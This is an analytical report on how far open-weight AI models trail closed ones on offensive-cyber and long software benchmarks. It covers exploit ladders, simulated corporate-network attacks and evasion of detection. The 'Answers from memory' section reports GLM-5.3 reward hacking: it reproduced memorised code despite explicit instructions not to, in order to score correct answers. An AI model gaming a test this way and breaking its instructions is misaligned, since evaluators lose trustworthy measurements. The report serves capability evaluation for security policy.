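ExploitBench is also less strict than ExploitGym about which flaw a model uses. On the upper rungs, its grader checks what the submitted code can do but not how. Nearly a third of Mythos Preview's successes on ExploitGym used a flaw other than the intended one, so some ExploitBench successes may have done so too. This matters little for comparing models' general skill but more for a security team judging whether a particular flaw is easy to exploit, so the institute advised checking the submitted code first.

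### Where on the ladder the gap lies

The number of complete exploits shows the difference between models more clearly than the overall score, though testers have counted it in different ways:

| Tester and date (2026) | Model | Weights | Complete exploits on ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May | Mythos Preview | closed | 21 of 41 flaws, best of six attempts |
| UK AISI and CAISI, July | strongest models | closed | 20 of 41 flaws on average |
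| UK AISI and CAISI, July | Kimi K3 | open | 0 of 41 flaws |
| Anthropic, September | Mythos Preview | closed | 56 of 410 attempts |
| Anthropic, September | GLM-5.3 | open | 50 of 410 attempts |
| Japan AISI, October | GLM-5.3 | open | 7 of 41 attempts |
| Japan AISI, October | GLM-5.2 | open | 0 of 41 attempts |

Mythos Preview's May and September results look inconsistent because one counts flaws and the other counts attempts. Suppose a model can exploit half of the flaws and succeeds on a quarter of its attempts at those. One attempt in eight would succeed overall, but after six attempts at every flaw, the model would have exploited about 40% of them. For the same reason, GLM-5.3, which succeeded in seven of 41 single attempts, might exploit more than seven of the flaws if it had more attempts at each.

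In July, the gap between the best open-weight and the best closed models was widest at the top. Kimi K3 had more than half of Mythos Preview's overall score but none of its complete exploits. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8, a closed model, differed mainly in the middle of the ladder. In the Japanese test, both almost never reached T1, but Opus 4.8 reached T3 or higher on 19 flaws and GLM-5.2 on five. Only a few of the strongest closed models therefore had a clear lead on the top rungs.

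GLM-5.3 was the first open-weight model to join them. Its results on Anthropic's tests were close to Mythos Preview's. Together with the independent result from Japan, this is good evidence that the gap opened by the April models had largely closed by August. Cheng and colleagues had expected models at the level of Mythos Preview to become widely available within 6 to 12 months of May, but on this skill an open-weight model reached that level in about three months.

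GLM-5.3 had caught up with the frontier of April, but by August Anthropic had a stronger model, the restricted Mythos 5. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters on the day of GLM-5.3's release that, by Z.ai's own figures, it scored 54.4% on ExploitBench and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. Most of the gap is probably on the upper rungs, since GLM-5.3 already reached the middle of the ladder on three-quarters of the flaws.

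### GPT-6 Cyber

Closed frontier models have advanced again since then. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber on November 5, saying it had trained the model to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within limits that researchers set. The model is a version of the general-purpose GPT-6 Astra specialised for security work, and at first only a small group of approved customers could use it. OpenAI rated its hacking ability "Critical" on the company's own risk scale, one level above the earlier GPT-5.6 Cyber.

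Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, up from 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. In a separate test on the Linux kernel, GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 known flaws and built working exploits for 948 of them. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol built 166 working exploits in the same scaffold.

These figures compare OpenAI's models only with one another, so they can't be used to calculate GLM-5.3's lag. GPT-6 Cyber's 48.5% can also be safely compared with the 17% that Mythos Preview scored in May only if OpenAI used the same two-hour limit and left the same defences switched off. The growth from one OpenAI model to the next is better evidence. GPT-6 Cyber built more than five times as many Linux exploits as GPT-5.6 Sol, so matching the closed models of April does not put an open-weight model close to the strongest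 closed models of November.

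## Attacks on simulated company networks

A working exploit usually gives an attacker control of one program on one computer. To steal a company's research, the attacker still has to find other computers on the network, collect passwords, gain higher privileges and move from machine to machine. Getting stuck at any stage can end the attack. Testers measure how well an agent carries out these steps on a cyber range, a simulated network that it can attack without harming anyone.

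### The Last Ones

UK AISI compares open-weight and closed models on The Last Ones, a range that simulates a corporate network of about 20 computers in four subnets (separate sections of the network). Experts built the range with a 32-step route through the network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete. The agent starts with access to the network, so the test leaves out the first break-in. Each model gets 10 runs of up to 100 million tokens. AISI records the average number of steps the model completes and how many runs reach the end.

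GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a closed model released just under seven months earlier. It reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, where it stalled. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released seven months before it, so V4 Pro trailed by more than seven months on this range, compared with five on AISI's short tasks. Sonnet 4.5 was not among the strongest closed models at hacking even when it was released. AISI found broadly the same pattern on its other ranges.

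Kimi K3 got further, reaching step 17 on average in UK AISI and CAISI's July assessment, compared with 28.5 for the strongest US models. It completed the whole attack in one run out of ten. Four publicly released closed models had already done so at least once, and the best two completed it in six and seven runs out of ten.

Kimi K3's average depends heavily on its one complete run. The other nine runs must have averaged about 15 steps. The strongest closed models got further even in their failed runs, which averaged about 22 steps if the models that completed six and seven runs are also the ones that averaged 28.5 steps overall.

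Ten runs give only a rough completion rate. If Kimi K3's true rate were 40%, it would complete one or none out of ten about 5% of the time, so its true rate is probably lower. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first closed model to finish the range. The news site Yellow reported in *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* that the first version of Mythos Preview completed three runs out of ten, as did GPT-5.5, and that a later version completed six. The difference between Kimi K3's one completed run and the first version's three could easily be chance. Going by first completions, Kimi K3 trailed by three months, which is best read as a minimum.

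Two models with similar scores on single tasks could perform very differently on a simulated network, because small differences in reliability compound over a long attack. An agent that gets through each step 93% of the time would complete 32 steps in a row on about 10% of runs. At 98.7% per step, it would do so on about 66%. The steps on a real network are not equally hard, though, and GLM-5.2's stall at step 11 suggests that a few difficult steps account for much of the gap.

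AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence than its short tasks because it has far fewer of them. Repeating runs does not solve this, because ten runs on one network show only how reliably a model attacks that network. If one step happens to suit a model badly, the runs will not show what it could have done on the later steps. AISI also cannot tell from the step counts whether a model stalls because it lacks the security skill for the next step or because it cannot keep a long task going.

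Other researchers have had few networks on which to check such results. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University wrote in *AgentCyberRange* that limited access to open, reproducible ranges with many machines was holding back this kind of testing. They published their own set of ranges in June.

A full run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. About 70 runs of V4 Pro cost as much as one run of Opus, so, as on the short tasks, the cheaper model can be run far more often on the same budget. But extra runs help only if the model sometimes gets past the step where it usually stops.

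On a real network, each failed attempt would also give defenders another chance to notice the attack. The Last Ones has no defenders or defensive software, and the agent is not penalized for setting off alerts. UK AISI and CAISI therefore concluded from Kimi K3's complete run only that it could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems without human help, if someone told it to and gave it access to the network.

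### Zero Energy

AISI's hardest range so far, Zero Energy, simulates the network of an invented company doing sensitive commercial research, with no deliberately planted attack route. The range took five months to build, and AISI worked on it with the US security company SpecterOps, as Zorz (2026) reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the security design. AISI published the first results on December 1, 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*.

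The network has separate corporate, management and research sections. Its defences include signed or encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and software that monitors the computers for malicious activity. The agent starts on a computer with network access but has no login details for the company's systems. AISI tells it only its objective, which is to gain administrator control of the Windows systems in the research section.

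AISI tested three OpenAI models:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time per solve | Median cost per solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | | |

An unrelated technical fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early. Many headlines cited GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, but its typical run took nearly three times as long. A model that solved this range 75% of the time would solve 12 runs in a row about 3% of the time, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on it is probably above 75%. Its median run used 73.1 million tokens, fewer than AISI allows on The Last Ones.

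To get in, the two Astra models formed hypotheses about the systems they were attacking, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI was struck by this approach, which it had not seen on its earlier ranges. There, the agent only had to find a route that someone had left for it.

No open-weight model has a published result on Zero Energy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names only the three OpenAI models in the table, all closed. AISI expects to test other developers' models in future. For now, the Zero Energy results show how much frontier models have improved, but not how far open-weight models trail them in score or time.

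GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every attempt. GLM-5.3 would probably fail too, since it came out a month later and its exploit scores were close to those of closed models from April. This guess is shaky because exploit building is only one of the skills the range requires, and AISI noted that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

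Several conditions made Zero Energy easier than AISI intended. A misconfigured router let the agents reach protected internal systems from the start. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), this meant the models began roughly where an attacker with a foothold inside the company would. AISI had to switch off one group of Windows protections that worked badly in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September onwards. Automated defences were running, but no security team was watching.

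Other conditions may have made the test harder. The network was small and had no cloud systems or real users, so it offered fewer ways in than most companies' networks do, and the agents had no internet access. AISI ran the models without OpenAI's cyber safeguards. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the GPT-6.2 Astra runs, from November 10 to 13, used a pre-release version.

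AISI plans to test two starting points separately in the next version of the range, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside it. That would show whether a model is better at breaking in or at moving around afterwards. The distinction matters for the comparison with open-weight models because The Last Ones tests only movement inside the network.

### Scenarios based on real incidents

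Irregular, a private AI security company, has tested the leading open-weight models on CyScenarioBench, its own suite of multi-stage attacks that draws on real incidents. In each scenario, the agent has to choose a route, carry out steps that depend on one another and recover from failures.

At the end of 2025, every model with a public evaluation scored zero on the suite. Closed models began completing scenarios in early 2026, starting with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December. GLM-5.2 completed none, according to Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. It often finished scouting or an early stage of the attack but got no further. Irregular judged its overall hacking ability in a similar range to that of the closed models GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but all three did better on the scenarios.

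Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to complete an attack on a simulated company network. In October Irregular published results for GLM-5.3, which completed three of 13 scenarios at least once and refused none. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, describes how it used access to one application to reach internal services, worked across several machines and repaired its own scripts. Irregular called GLM-5.3's result the strongest it had recorded for an open-weight model.

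Measured by the first completed scenario, open-weight models trailed by about seven months, the gap between the releases of GPT-5.2 and Kimi K3. That is close to GLM-5.2's lag on The Last Ones and longer than its four-month lag on short tasks. Two testers thus found that open-weight models trailed by more on long attacks than on short exercises in mid-2026. A first success is a low bar, though, and GLM-5.3's result of "at least once" doesn't show how often it would succeed again. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

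The gap looked wider on FrontierCyber, Irregular's suite of open-ended vulnerability research tasks on real targets. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both made some progress but solved none of the tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's model consistently found and exploited serious flaws across a range of targets, but did not break into fully hardened ones.

Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra also hint at how adding the missing defenders might change the results. On short exercises, the model succeeded every time at simulated network attacks and at finding and exploiting flaws. It succeeded only 52% of the time on evasion exercises, which Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes as avoiding detection by security controls. GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost the same, at 51%. The strongest closed models may therefore do worse on a defended network than their range results suggest. GLM-5.3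 has no comparable published score for evasion, so adding defenders could either widen or narrow the gap.

### Answers from memory

Irregular also examined how GLM-5.3 reached its answers in tests separate from the 13 scenarios. In one, researchers added flaws to open-source code and asked the model to find them. A model that remembers the original code can notice what has changed without analysing the program. Irregular reviewed the records of successful runs with the help of AI agents and found that recalled code had contributed to roughly 80% of them. In some runs it gave the model an early clue, and in others it only supported what the model had already found.

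That test did not forbid the use of memory. In a second test, Irregular explicitly told GLM-5.3 not to write out code it remembered, but the model repeatedly did, word for word, and used the code to reach correct answers. The researchers called this reward hacking, which means getting the result a test rewards in a way that defeats the test's purpose. A grader that checked only the final answers would have counted these runs as successes.

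The reported cheating, in which GLM-5.3 broke instructions, happened in tests separate from the network attacks, so it doesn't invalidate the three completed scenarios. It does weaken any claim about how well GLM-5.3 finds new flaws, since the model would not have a company's private code in its memory.

The effect on the comparison with closed models is less clear. Irregular had also seen closed models use remembered code, which may raise the scores of both groups. If it raised them equally, the measured gap would be about right even though both scores were too high.

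Irregular has a commercial interest in these findings because it tests and secures AI models for a living, and evidence that a popular model is dangerous and ignores instructions helps create demand for that work. But its ranking of the models agrees with the governments' results, since UK AISI and CAISI also found Kimi K3 ahead of GLM-5.2 on The Last Ones.

### The Cyber Weapon Index

Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting company that does much of its work for the US government, published a broader ranking in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026). It tested 18 American and Chinese models as attackers with no human help and gave each a score on what it calls the Cyber Weapon Index. The index is the average of two scores:

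- The Vulnerability Research Score measures how well a model finds flaws in compiled programs without seeing the source code. The easy test uses planted flaws in a small section of code, and the difficult one asks for previously unknown flaws in a large section.
- The Kill Chain Attainment Score measures how far a model gets through an attack on a company network. The attack has seven stages, from scouting the network to controlling the domain, the system that manages a company's accounts and computers. Booz Allen runs the test both with and without giving the model login credentials.

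Booz Allen based its scores on network traffic and the computers' logs and ignored the models' own reports. This is a strength, because an agent may report success after a failed attack.

In the original ranking, Claude Mythos came first, with 74 for finding flaws and 86 for the network attack, which gives an index of 80. Only one of the 18 models could carry out the full attack. Booz Allen also reported that four models reached full control of the domain, another four moved between machines, two got as far as collecting credentials, and all but one broke into the network. The models therefore differed mostly in what they did after breaking in.

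These counts do not measure how far open-weight models trail, because Booz Allen groups models by country and counts open-weight and closed models together. The index also combines different skills into one number, as CAISI's ability scale does, so the Kill Chain Attainment Score is the better measure of the skill that ranges test.

Booz Allen has since reissued the report with an addendum covering more recent models. It left the original text unchanged but stated that the addendum's rankings replace the earlier ones where noted. The 18-model results are therefore a 2026 baseline rather than a current ranking, and the addendum is the better source for comparing particular models.

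Booz Allen also has a reason to make the threat look urgent. Its report argues that the United States must speed up its use of AI agents for attack and defence, and the company could sell the government that work. This interest affects the report's conclusions more than its figures for how far each model got, which come from logs. The claim that the wider field is "close behind" the leader deserves more caution, since 17 of the 18 models could not finish the attack.

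## Long software tasks outside security

Much of what an agent does during a cyberattack is ordinary software work, such as reading unfamiliar code, writing programs, interpreting error messages and keeping track of what it has tried. If open-weight models also trail closed ones on long software tasks that need no security skill, weaker general agent ability probably explains part of their gap on hacking tests.

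### CAISI's two software tests

In CAISI's PortBench, the agent must rewrite a command-line tool (a program run by typing commands) in a different programming language. The score is the highest share of hidden test cases that the new version passes, so an incomplete program earns partial credit. The tasks are private.

CAISI uses 489 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark. Each problem is a real issue reported in one of 12 open-source projects. The agent gets the project's code and the report, and has to fix the issue so that the relevant tests pass.

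| Model | Weights | PortBench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | closed | 80.1% ± 2.5 | 89.6% ± 1.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | closed | 78.0% ± 2.6 | 81.0% ± 1.8 |
| Opus 4.8 | closed | 60.7% ± 4.0 | 87.1% ± 1.5 |
| Opus 4.6 | closed | 60% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | open | 43.8% ± 5.4 | 73.6% ± 2.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | open | 41.7% ± 4.5 | 75.3% ± 2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | closed | 41% | 73% |

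The margins are standard errors. The scores for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini come from CAISI's May evaluation of V4 Pro, which gave no margins.

GPT-5.5 led GLM-5.2 by 36 points on PortBench but by only six on SWE-bench Verified. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as good as Opus 4.6 at hacking, but GLM-5.2 scored 18 points lower on PortBench. GLM-5.2 came out four months after Opus 4.6, so its lag on PortBench must be more than four months. How much more is unclear, because the only closed model it matches in the table is GPT-5.4 mini, which already trailed larger models when it came out.

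Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding. CAISI disagreed because of the PortBench result, which is the better guide to how the model handles an unfamiliar project.

### Why SWE-bench Verified shows a smaller gap

One possible reason is that developers trained their models on the public tasks. The issues in SWE-bench Verified come from real projects, so the fixes are online. Hamin and Edelman gave looking up these fixes as an example of unintended success, along with the lookups on Cybench.

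The Substack writer scaling01 (2026) argued in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that developers can also train models for well-known public tests, which would make Chinese models look closer to American ones than they are.

But GPT-5.4 mini, a closed model, scored within three points of V4 Pro on both tests. If training on public tasks raised V4 Pro's score on SWE-bench Verified, something must have raised GPT-5.4 mini's by about as much. OpenAI could have trained on the same tasks, but a simpler explanation is that the test doesn't distinguish well between weaker and stronger models.

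Easy tasks could make the gap between models look smaller on SWE-bench Verified than on PortBench. Converting the scores to odds removes only part of the difference between the tests. If the share of tests passed is treated as a success rate, GPT-5.5's odds of success were about 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on SWE-bench Verified and five times on PortBench. Opus 4.6's odds were 1.2 times GLM-5.2's on SWE-bench Verified and 2.1 times on PortBench. The conversion doesn't fully correct for easy tasks, because if almost every model solves the same easy problems and fails the same few hard ones, their scores will be close however they are expressed.

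Token budgets explain less, because CAISI gives every model the same budget on a given test, one million weighted tokens per task on PortBench and 500,000 on SWE-bench Verified. CAISI says its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its prompt, scaffold and budget. SWE-bench Verified scores are also close together in other setups. In February 2026, Willison, who writes a blog on AI and programming, published a chart of the top ten models, in which the open-weight MiniMax M2.5 had 75.8%, Opus 4.6 had 75.6% and the open-weight GLM-5 had 72.8%.

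*DeepSWE*, a test launched in May 2026, offers a check on CAISI's result because its authors wrote the tasks from scratch instead of collecting old issues. As Epoch AI describes the test, every model works in the same simple scaffold and attempts the full set of tasks four times. The launch results were far more spread out than those on SWE-bench Verified:

| Model | Weights | Tasks solved on *DeepSWE* |
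|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | closed | 70% ± 4 |
| Opus 4.7 | closed | 54% ± 5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | closed | 24% ± 4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | open | 24% ± 4 |
| GLM-5.1 | open | 18% ± 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | closed | 10% ± 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | open | 8% ± 2 |

V4 Pro solved a third as many tasks as GPT-5.4 mini, although the two were nearly level on both of CAISI's tests. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a closed model, did worse than two of the open-weight models. The large gap therefore separated the best OpenAI and Anthropic models from all the others, including some closed models.

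The new tasks are also longer, needing 5.5 times as much code as those in SWE-bench Pro, another software test, according to the launch announcement. *DeepSWE* therefore can't show whether open-weight models fell behind because the tasks were new or because they were long. Like PortBench, though, it shows that SWE-bench Verified makes the gap look much smaller than it is.

### METR's time horizons

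METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the length of a task by how long it takes people. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do on their own, pays skilled people to attempt its tasks and records their times. It then fits a curve to each model's results, and the model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. Agents usually finish much faster than people, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may work for less than two hours. Most of the tasks are software engineering and machine learning, with some cybersecurity.

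In June 2025, METR published results for six DeepSeek and Qwen models and judged the mid-2025 DeepSeek models about level with the frontier of late 2024. The table matches some of these models, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, with the leading closed model whose horizon was closest:

| Open-weight model | Released | 50% horizon | Closest earlier closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 5 minutes | GPT-4, 5 minutes | 18 months |
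| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 18 minutes | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 18 minutes | 6 months |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 27 minutes | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version), 29 minutes | 3 months |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | May 2025 | 31 minutes | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version), 29 minutes | 7 months |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 58 minutes | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 54 minutes | 8 months |

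The figure for Kimi K2 Thinking comes from a comment on *How far behind are open models?*. The lag estimates are rough because the horizons are uncertain. METR's interval for R1-0528 is 13 to 64 minutes, which would allow a lag of three to 11 months. METR also spent about one working day per model on elicitation, less than it had spent on some earlier models, so it may have underestimated what the DeepSeek and Qwen models could do.

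The estimate for Kimi K2 Thinking fits the general rate of progress. GPT-5, released three months earlier, had a horizon of about 137 minutes, 2.4 times as long as Kimi K2 Thinking's. Scaling01 estimates that horizons double about every four months, so a 2.4-fold difference is about five months of progress. Adding the three months between the releases gives a lag of about eight months.

R1-0528 fell further behind o3, OpenAI's leading model at the time, when the required success rate rose from 50% to 80%. Its 50% horizon was a third as long as o3's, but its 80% horizon was less than a fifth as long (under four minutes, compared with 20). Such unreliability would add up over a long attack. Kimi K2 Thinking did not have the same weakness, since its 80% horizon of 15 minutes equalled Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

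*louismegatron s shortform* uses METR's data to compare Chinese models with American rivals released at about the same time, and argues that running the cheaper model twice might make up for its shorter horizon. The calculation treats each attempt as independent, which METR's results suggest overstates the benefit of a second run. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed third, a second attempt at every task would raise the share solved from 50% to 58%, compared with 75% if attempts were independent.

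METR measured OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, but its updates from December 2025 to May 2026 added only closed models. Testing open-weight models takes extra work because METR has to find a hosting company that runs them correctly and keeps no record of the private test tasks. The test has also become too easy for the strongest closed models. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

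### Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench is a public set of command-line tasks for agents, mostly outside security. Open-weight models are close to the frontier on version 2.1. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard* shows the open-weight Kimi K3 at 80.9%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 80.5% and the newer Opus 5.5 at 87.6%, all in the same scaffold. The tasks are short, though, taking Kimi K3 about ten minutes on average and Fable 5 about eight.

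Terminal-Bench's developers thought many of these tasks had become too easy to separate the best models, so in summer 2026 they published version 3.0, with 74 harder and longer tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.4% of them, Fable 5 33.8%, Opus 4.8 21.1% and GLM-5.2 5.1%. GLM-5.2 came last of the eight models tested, behind the small GPT-5.6 Luna at 14.3%.

GLM-5.2 ran in Claude Code, the scaffold Anthropic built for its own models, which may have lowered its score. But GLM-5.1 was only 11 points behind Opus 4.7 in Terminal-Bench's own version 2.1 runs, where both models used Claude Code. Attempts that timed out or ended in an error may also have lowered GLM-5.2's score. In version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's developers gave every task an eight-hour limit, fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, two of them because solutions had appeared online.

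By late November the order at the top had changed. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* puts Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro first at 67.2%, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 65.2% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 64.1%. The benchmark has 66 tasks and its standard error can reach six points, so the three models are effectively tied. Kimi's score is evidence about open-weight models only if Moonshot has published K3.1 Pro's weights, as it did K3's. Most of the tasks had been public since the summer, so developers could have used them in training.

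Z.ai's own tests also show a large gain on version 3.0, from 4.6% for GLM-5.2 to 28.3% for GLM-5.3.

### FrontierSWE

FrontierSWE has some of the longest tasks in any public comparison. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes 34 projects, such as rewriting the version-control program git in the programming language Zig or training a weather forecasting model. An agent gets up to 20 hours for each project and attempts it five times.

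In August, before version 2 came out, GLM-5.3 ranked second on the FrontierSWE leaderboard, behind Fable 5, according to the business news site KrASIA. GLM-5.2 ranked fifth. GLM-5.3 was competitive, but its average rank of 4.50 was behind Fable 5's 2.88. Average rank doesn't show how much better one model's work is than another's. Still, GLM-5.3 probably couldn't have come second without being able to keep a long project going.

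The results for Kimi K3, released a month before GLM-5.3, also point to a modest lag. In July, Snorkel AI (2026) tested Kimi K3 and another open-weight model, MiniMax M3, on software engineering and found that they performed like the previous generation of closed models, at low cost.

### How general the gap is

In mid-2026, the gap on ordinary software work was at least as wide as the gap on short hacking tasks. Opus 4.6's odds of success were about 1.3 times GLM-5.2's on CAISI's 285 capture-the-flag challenges and 2.1 times on PortBench. The scores have wide margins of error, so the difference between these ratios is uncertain, but there is no sign here that GLM-5.2 was unusually weak at security.

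GLM-5.2 did not trail on every long task. In PostTrainBench, the agent has to improve four language models by training them further. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that GLM-5.2 scored 34.3%, Opus 4.8 34.1% and Fable 5 30.7%. On AA-Briefcase, a private test of producing business documents, GLM-5.2 was well behind Fable 5 but came third overall. Its weakness was therefore probably limited to certain kinds of long work, including large programming projects.

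Later results on professional work also show a smaller gap. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* covers 122 long tasks from 55 branches of industry. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Opus 5.5 both completed 43.4% of them, just behind Gemini 4 Carbon at 45.9%. The tasks are public and each model used a different scaffold, so the result is weaker evidence of parity than a held-out test would be.

Closed models' lead in hacking cannot come entirely from security knowledge. In the same months that GLM-5.2 stalled partway through AISI's simulated corporate network, it also trailed closed models by a wide margin on PortBench and Terminal-Bench 3.0, where most of the work did not involve hacking.

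## What developers report about their own models

On the day an open-weight model comes out, the only scores for it are usually its developer's own. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 about a month after the launch, and Japan's AI Safety Institute followed six weeks later. Developers choose which test results to publish and which rival models to compare against, and some publish nothing about hacking.

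### Llama and Qwen

Meta published security tests along with its open-weight models early on. In July 2024 it reported a study in which 62 volunteers from its staff, half of them security experts, attempted hacking challenges with and without the largest Llama 3 model. The model made no significant difference to their results. Meta also had two Llama 3 models attack a simulated network on their own. The models found open network services but failed to break in on any of 43 runs. Both tests measured whether Llama added to what an attacker could already do, not how far it trailed closed models.

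Alibaba has made fewer claims about hacking. The project page for its Qwen models lists gains for Qwen3.8 in coding, professional work, research and long agent tasks, but the page's introduction to the model doesn't mention security. This matters more now because in August 2026 Alibaba published the weights of a model in its top "Max" class for the first time.

*XekRung Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's security division, describes a much smaller model, built on Qwen3-8B and trained further on security material. The model averaged 81.0% on 15 tests of threat intelligence, vulnerability analysis, security knowledge and professional certification, compared with 72.0% for Qwen3-8B and 77.6% for Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. Llama-3.3-70B has almost nine times as many parameters as Qwen3-8B but led it by less than six points. The tests mostly measure knowledge, so the scores are weak evidence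 about whether a model could carry out an attack.

### Two pictures of DeepSeek V4

When DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, it published the model's scores on 22 benchmarks, none of which measured hacking. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 or came within three points of it on most of them. CAISI estimated that these scores put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, about two months behind the frontier, while CAISI's own tests put it about eight months behind.

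The two sets of tests share only two benchmarks, GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) and SWE-bench Verified:

| Test | Tester | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | DeepSeek | 90.1% | 91.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | CAISI | 90% | 91% |
| SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek | 80.6% | 80.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | CAISI | 74% | 79% |
| 285 capture-the-flag challenges | CAISI | 32% (estimate) | 46% |
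| PortBench | CAISI | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | CAISI | 46% | 63% |

CAISI's and DeepSeek's results agree almost exactly on GPQA Diamond, which CAISI used to check that it was running V4 Pro correctly. On SWE-bench Verified, V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by five points in CAISI's tests and hardly at all in DeepSeek's. The wide gaps, 14 to 17 points, are on the three tests Brand and Lambert singled out, which DeepSeek did not use.

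Those three tests also count heavily in CAISI's overall result, because CAISI weights each subject area equally and splits that weight among the area's tests. The capture-the-flag challenges were the only hacking test V4 Pro took, and ARC-AGI-2 was the only test of abstract reasoning. If CAISI applied its weights to the nine tests alone, each of these would count for a fifth of the total and PortBench for a tenth, giving the three about half the weight. On the resulting scale, V4 Pro was 199 points below Opus 4.6, which means its odds of solving a given task were about a third of Opus 4.6's.

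DeepSeek's choice of rival models also made V4 Pro look stronger. The newsletter handyai noted in *Model Drop* that Anthropic had replaced Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.7 a week before V4's launch, and that OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same day as V4. On SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4.7 scored 87.6%, seven points above V4 Pro.

DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), puts V4 Pro roughly three to six months behind the best closed models on reasoning. It says that V4 Pro approached the level of Opus 4.5, then five months old, in DeepSeek's internal tests of agent work. UK AISI also matched V4 Pro to Opus 4.5 on hacking. DeepSeek's written assessment was therefore closer to the outside results than its benchmark table was.

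### CyberGym

Z.ai introduced GLM-5.2 mainly as a model for coding and long tasks. The text of its project page, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, discusses coding scores but not hacking scores. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it made hacking a main theme, and its strongest claim was about the CyberGym test.

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 1,507 known flaws, drawn from Google's OSS-Fuzz, in 188 open-source projects. The agent receives a program's source code from before the flaw was fixed and a description of the flaw, typically about 24 words long. It must write an input that makes the program crash because of that flaw, and it can see the result of each attempt and try again. An attempt succeeds if the input crashes the old version of the program but not the fixed one.

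The tasks are hard mostly because the programs are large. The median project has 387,491 lines of code, and the agent has to work out how an input travels from the program's entry point to the faulty part. GPT-5 had the best result in 2025, 22% on a sample of 300 tasks.

Z.ai described GLM-5.3's CyberGym result as state of the art for "vulnerability discovery", but the standard version of the benchmark tells the agent what the flaw is and roughly where to look. When Wang and colleagues withheld the description, GPT-4.1's success rate fell from about 9% to 3.5%. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark of 920 flaws, tests whether agents can find a flaw, trigger it and write a fix.

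### GLM-5.3's launch claims

Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports these scores:

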